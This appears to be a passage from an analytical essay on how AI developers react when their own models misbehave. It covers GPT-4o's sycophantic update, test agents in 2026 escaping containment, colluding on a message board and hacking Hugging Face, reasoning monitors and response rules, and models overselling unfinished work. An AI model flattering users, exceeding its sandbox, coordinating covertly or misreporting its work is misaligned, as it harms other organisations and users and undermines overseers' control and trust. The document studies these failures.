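The pace of the targeting makes a weak review plausible. According to Newsweek, Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. If 20 officers had divided 1,000 targets among themselves over a 12-hour shift, they would have had about 14 minutes for each target. With 5,000 targets, they would have had less than three minutes for each.

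## How AI developers respond to misbehaviour by their own models

The company that builds an AI model knows more about it than most organisations that deploy it. The developer can read the model's written reasoning, run the same task thousands of times and change the training. Its own staff also use the model heavily for research and coding. A model can do things its developer has tried to train it not to do, which is a different kind of fault from the New York chatbot's errors about the law. Developers' reactions are therefore the best available evidence on whether misaligned behaviour, rather than ordinary error, leads a deployer to limit or stop its use of a model.

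However, most of that evidence comes from the developers themselves. Unlike most deployers, they can also retrain the model and release a better one, so a developer that withdraws a faulty version may not be using or selling any less AI.

### The flattering version of GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

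OpenAI blamed several training changes that had each looked harmless. One of them rewarded the model when users clicked "thumbs up". People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI thinks this signal weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. The company's automated tests looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new version, but no test measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the test and trial results, and later called that the wrong decision.

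OpenAI's withdrawal shows that a developer can remove a misbehaving model within days, even when trial users prefer it. But the withdrawal caused OpenAI little disruption, because the earlier version was ready to replace the model and ChatGPT stayed available throughout. England also had a replacement ready, in the teachers' grades.

OpenAI's description of its old rules is more informative. Before this episode, its tests for hallucination and deception mostly tracked progress and didn't directly block launches, which is close to what the insensitivity reading predicts. OpenAI promised that from then on it would treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch, even if trial users were happy.

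### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit software flaws. It ran the tests with weaker safeguards than its products have, and it meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. Many of the agents had impossible tasks. They looked for ways to cheat, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

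Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, spent six days investigating at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack. They seem to have joined mainly to learn how the test was scored, because they expected the scorer to check how they had got their answers. The scorer didn't check this, so the attack gained them nothing. Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and took part anyway, while others refused.

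OpenAI missed several warnings. According to its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. In early July the agents caused an outage. Security staff repaired the damage without realising how much the agents had been communicating, and the tests resumed. OpenAI discovered the break-in through an alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had announced it. OpenAI already had a system for monitoring its models' written reasoning, but hadn't switched it on for these tests. It estimates that the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

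The developer was in the best position to understand the fault, but the people who saw the first signs weren't the ones deciding whether to continue. The developer continued at least partly because of a failure to pass on information, though from outside this looks like tolerance of a known flaw.

METR's account has limits too. OpenAI could remove non-public information and set the scope, which left out the earlier incidents in training. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also admits weighing the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, but stands by its conclusions.

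METR's investigators also had to hand much of their analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They knew the risks, but they had over a thousand very long transcripts and little time, and would presumably have had to leave most of the material unread otherwise.

### What OpenAI stopped and what it released

OpenAI deactivated the research model that had led the attack. It also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on its latest models intended for release. The pause lasted two weeks, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold at the end of August. The company now requires monitoring of models' reasoning in all training and testing that involves tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After one of the most severe alerts, staff are supposed to stop the activity unless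 they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the attack, in a smaller role, and OpenAI (2026) named it in the first public disclosure on 21 July. The company later reported that the incident hadn't affected the availability of its products. It had some reason to treat the product differently from the tests. In experiments after the attack, giving a model the same instructions and software environment as in ChatGPT could reduce its tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

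On 3 September, about six weeks after that disclosure, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. Astra hadn't taken part in the attack. In a new test based on the incident, Sol without safeguards overstepped its limits in 48% of cases and Astra in none. OpenAI told customers that they could therefore delegate tasks to Astra with confidence.

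That is advertising, but it shows what OpenAI thinks its customers want. If OpenAI is right, better alignment leads customers to hand over more work, contrary to the insensitivity reading. The test result is weaker evidence than it looks because OpenAI had been training its next generation of models against the behaviours seen in July. Six days after the release, the company amended its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to warn that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

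OpenAI halted the rollout of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. This is better evidence than the July shutdown that misbehaviour can delay a product, because OpenAI gave up, at least for a time, something it was already selling or about to sell.

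California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He accuses the company of misleading the public and of knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that every major AI lab faces the same problem and that it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. No court has ruled on the allegations.

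The complaint says OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing, although it had made only 27 cases public. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* also describes an alleged escape on 20 September, after the new safeguards were in place. OpenAI supposedly detected it within minutes, but the training run continued for another two hours. If that is true and the alert was of the most severe kind, staff broke the 30-minute rule within a month of its publication.

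The state wants up to $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents once, the total would be at most $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. A court could count violations differently, though. Bonta also wants the company to change how it works and give up any profits from the practices in question, which could cost it far more.

### A model caught trying to escape

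Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, argued in 2024 that developers might keep using a model even after catching it trying to escape. He imagined a company whose AI already did nearly all of its research. Some staff would be alarmed, but others could dismiss the attempt as one of the many strange things models do and suggest training the behaviour away. Switching the model off would also stop most of the company's work while its rivals were close behind.

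OpenAI called the July attack a "warning shot", stopped training and moved staff to safety work. But the model it shut down was a prototype that it had never planned to release. It kept the model that had customers, and released a stronger one within weeks. This fits Shlegeris's argument, but it also fits a more favourable explanation, that OpenAI had evidence that its safeguards worked in products and that the new model behaved better. The agents also weren't trying to escape from OpenAI permanently. Shlegeris was writing about the decision whether to switch off a misaligned model that does most of a company's work, which nobody has yet had to make.

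One reader on the Redwood Research blog compared developers to Boeing, which kept delivering the 737 MAX after the first crash until public anger and regulators forced it to stop after the second. The reader expected even less restraint over AI because its failures would be harder to see. The July attack was very visible, but partly because the agents had broken into another company, which announced it. An agent that misbehaved only inside OpenAI might have stayed out of the news. KTVU reports that Google disclosed in September, only after the Wall Street Journal asked, that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May.

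Milder misbehaviour doesn't seem to deter developers or users. In 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, also of Redwood Research, described how models in wide use oversell their work, presenting unfinished tasks as finished. A reader who replied to the Redwood Research post had noticed this with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and asked how anyone could tell a model that misrepresents its work from one that can't judge it accurately. Another mentioned agents in a public experiment, AI Village, that marked hacking exercises as completed without doing them. A third wondered whether a model that bluffs might be less dangerous than one that pursues a narrow objective at the expense of everything else.

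Users have to check a model's work whether it is bluffing or mistaken, so the difference may have little effect on how much they delegate. The difference matters more to developers because greater capability reduces mistakes but may not correct the goals a model has learned, a point CNAS made about targeting systems.

### Whether one company can hold back alone

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signatories included senior executives. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development, in case a slowdown becomes necessary. They wrote that companies and countries are "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".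 *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate, although both would gain if they cooperated.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* gives an early count in which 9.8% of staff at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its DeepMind lab had signed the letter. The count used LinkedIn for company sizes. People who sign such a letter are more worried than their colleagues, so the count doesn't show what most staff think.

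Anthropic's chief executive went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a stronger group of agents as misaligned as those in July could do catastrophic damage. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, but wanted governments to help companies coordinate on the pace. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still opposed a general pause but outlined a law with five elements, including risk assessments, independent testing and limits on speed. Companies would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

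David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, told Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman to "go ahead" and slow down on their own. In a post reprinted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he argued that their companies are far enough ahead to set the field's pace. If they would slow down only under the rules they prefer, he would consider that an attempt at regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation to serve themselves. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* similarly objects that new rules would burden small competitors more than Anthropic. It adds that METR gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic.

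The accusation of regulatory capture doesn't prove Amodei wrong, because a company can profit from a rule that is also needed. But it does make his statements about competition weak evidence, because a chief executive who wants rules for rivals has a reason to say that nobody can slow down without them. Sacks also has an interest, since he advises an administration that opposes a slowdown.

Sacks also wrote that customers already punish models that behave unpredictably, and that after the Hugging Face attack it was good business to trade some power for reliability. If he is right, a company that holds back to fix its model's behaviour loses less than Amodei fears, and the competitive penalty in the threshold model would be small. But customers might never learn of faults that show up only in internal testing.

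Companies' actions are better evidence than their statements. OpenAI paused training without waiting for anyone else. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and Amodei later said it had probably lost a significant part of a several-month lead as a result, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. In November Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, moved more than 100 extra staff to safety projects and introduced a 14-day wait before using its newest models to build better ones. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that no incident prompted the delay.

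These measures may be smaller than they sound. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic can check the original date or the new one, and that the company released new models on 22 September and 9 November while calling for a slower pace. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the six-week delay puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. He thinks the 14-day wait would do more, pushing back the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period in which AI takes over that research. Both figures come from a model of AI progress and are very uncertain.

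AI companies sometimes follow a rival that acts first. Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that after Anthropic promised access for outside evaluators in September, Altman said OpenAI would do the same. But Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that neither company has given evaluators everything it promised, partly because both want to protect trade secrets.

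Companies have held back alone for weeks, and Anthropic did so with Mythos for about four months, so the claim that no company can do this is too strong. But none of these examples shows that a company could hold back for a year or more while others carried on, and Lifland thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years.

### Dangerous capability and unreliability

Developers delay or restrict some models because they are too unreliable to use, and others because they are so capable that the wrong user could do great harm with them. These reasons are easy to confuse, but only cases of the first kind are direct evidence about whether developers deploy unreliable AI anyway.

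| Model | What the developer did | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Withdrew it after a few days | Misbehaviour |
| OpenAI's research model, July 2026 | Deactivated it | Misbehaviour |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Slowed the release, then restricted its strongest hacking abilities | Dangerous capability |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Halted the rollout | Misbehaviour |
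| Some new Anthropic models, November 2026 | Paused general release | Dangerous capability |

OpenAI slowed Astra's release to add safety tests after concluding that the model might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited group of organisations got the model first. Anthropic intends to pause general release until its filters against misuse improve, according to Tech Trenches, although Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* notes that the company has continued to update its top models. Both companies are concerned about a model that does what a malicious user wants. Better filters would get such a model released, but intent alignment alone wouldn't, because making the model more obedient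 could make it more dangerous.

Developers held back the other three models because of misbehaviour. They gave up little in two of those cases, since one model had a ready replacement and the other had no customers. GPT-6.1 Astra is therefore the only commercially important model in the table that a developer held back because it might not stay within its instructions. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude in fully autonomous weapons partly because of unreliability, but it kept selling the model for other uses.
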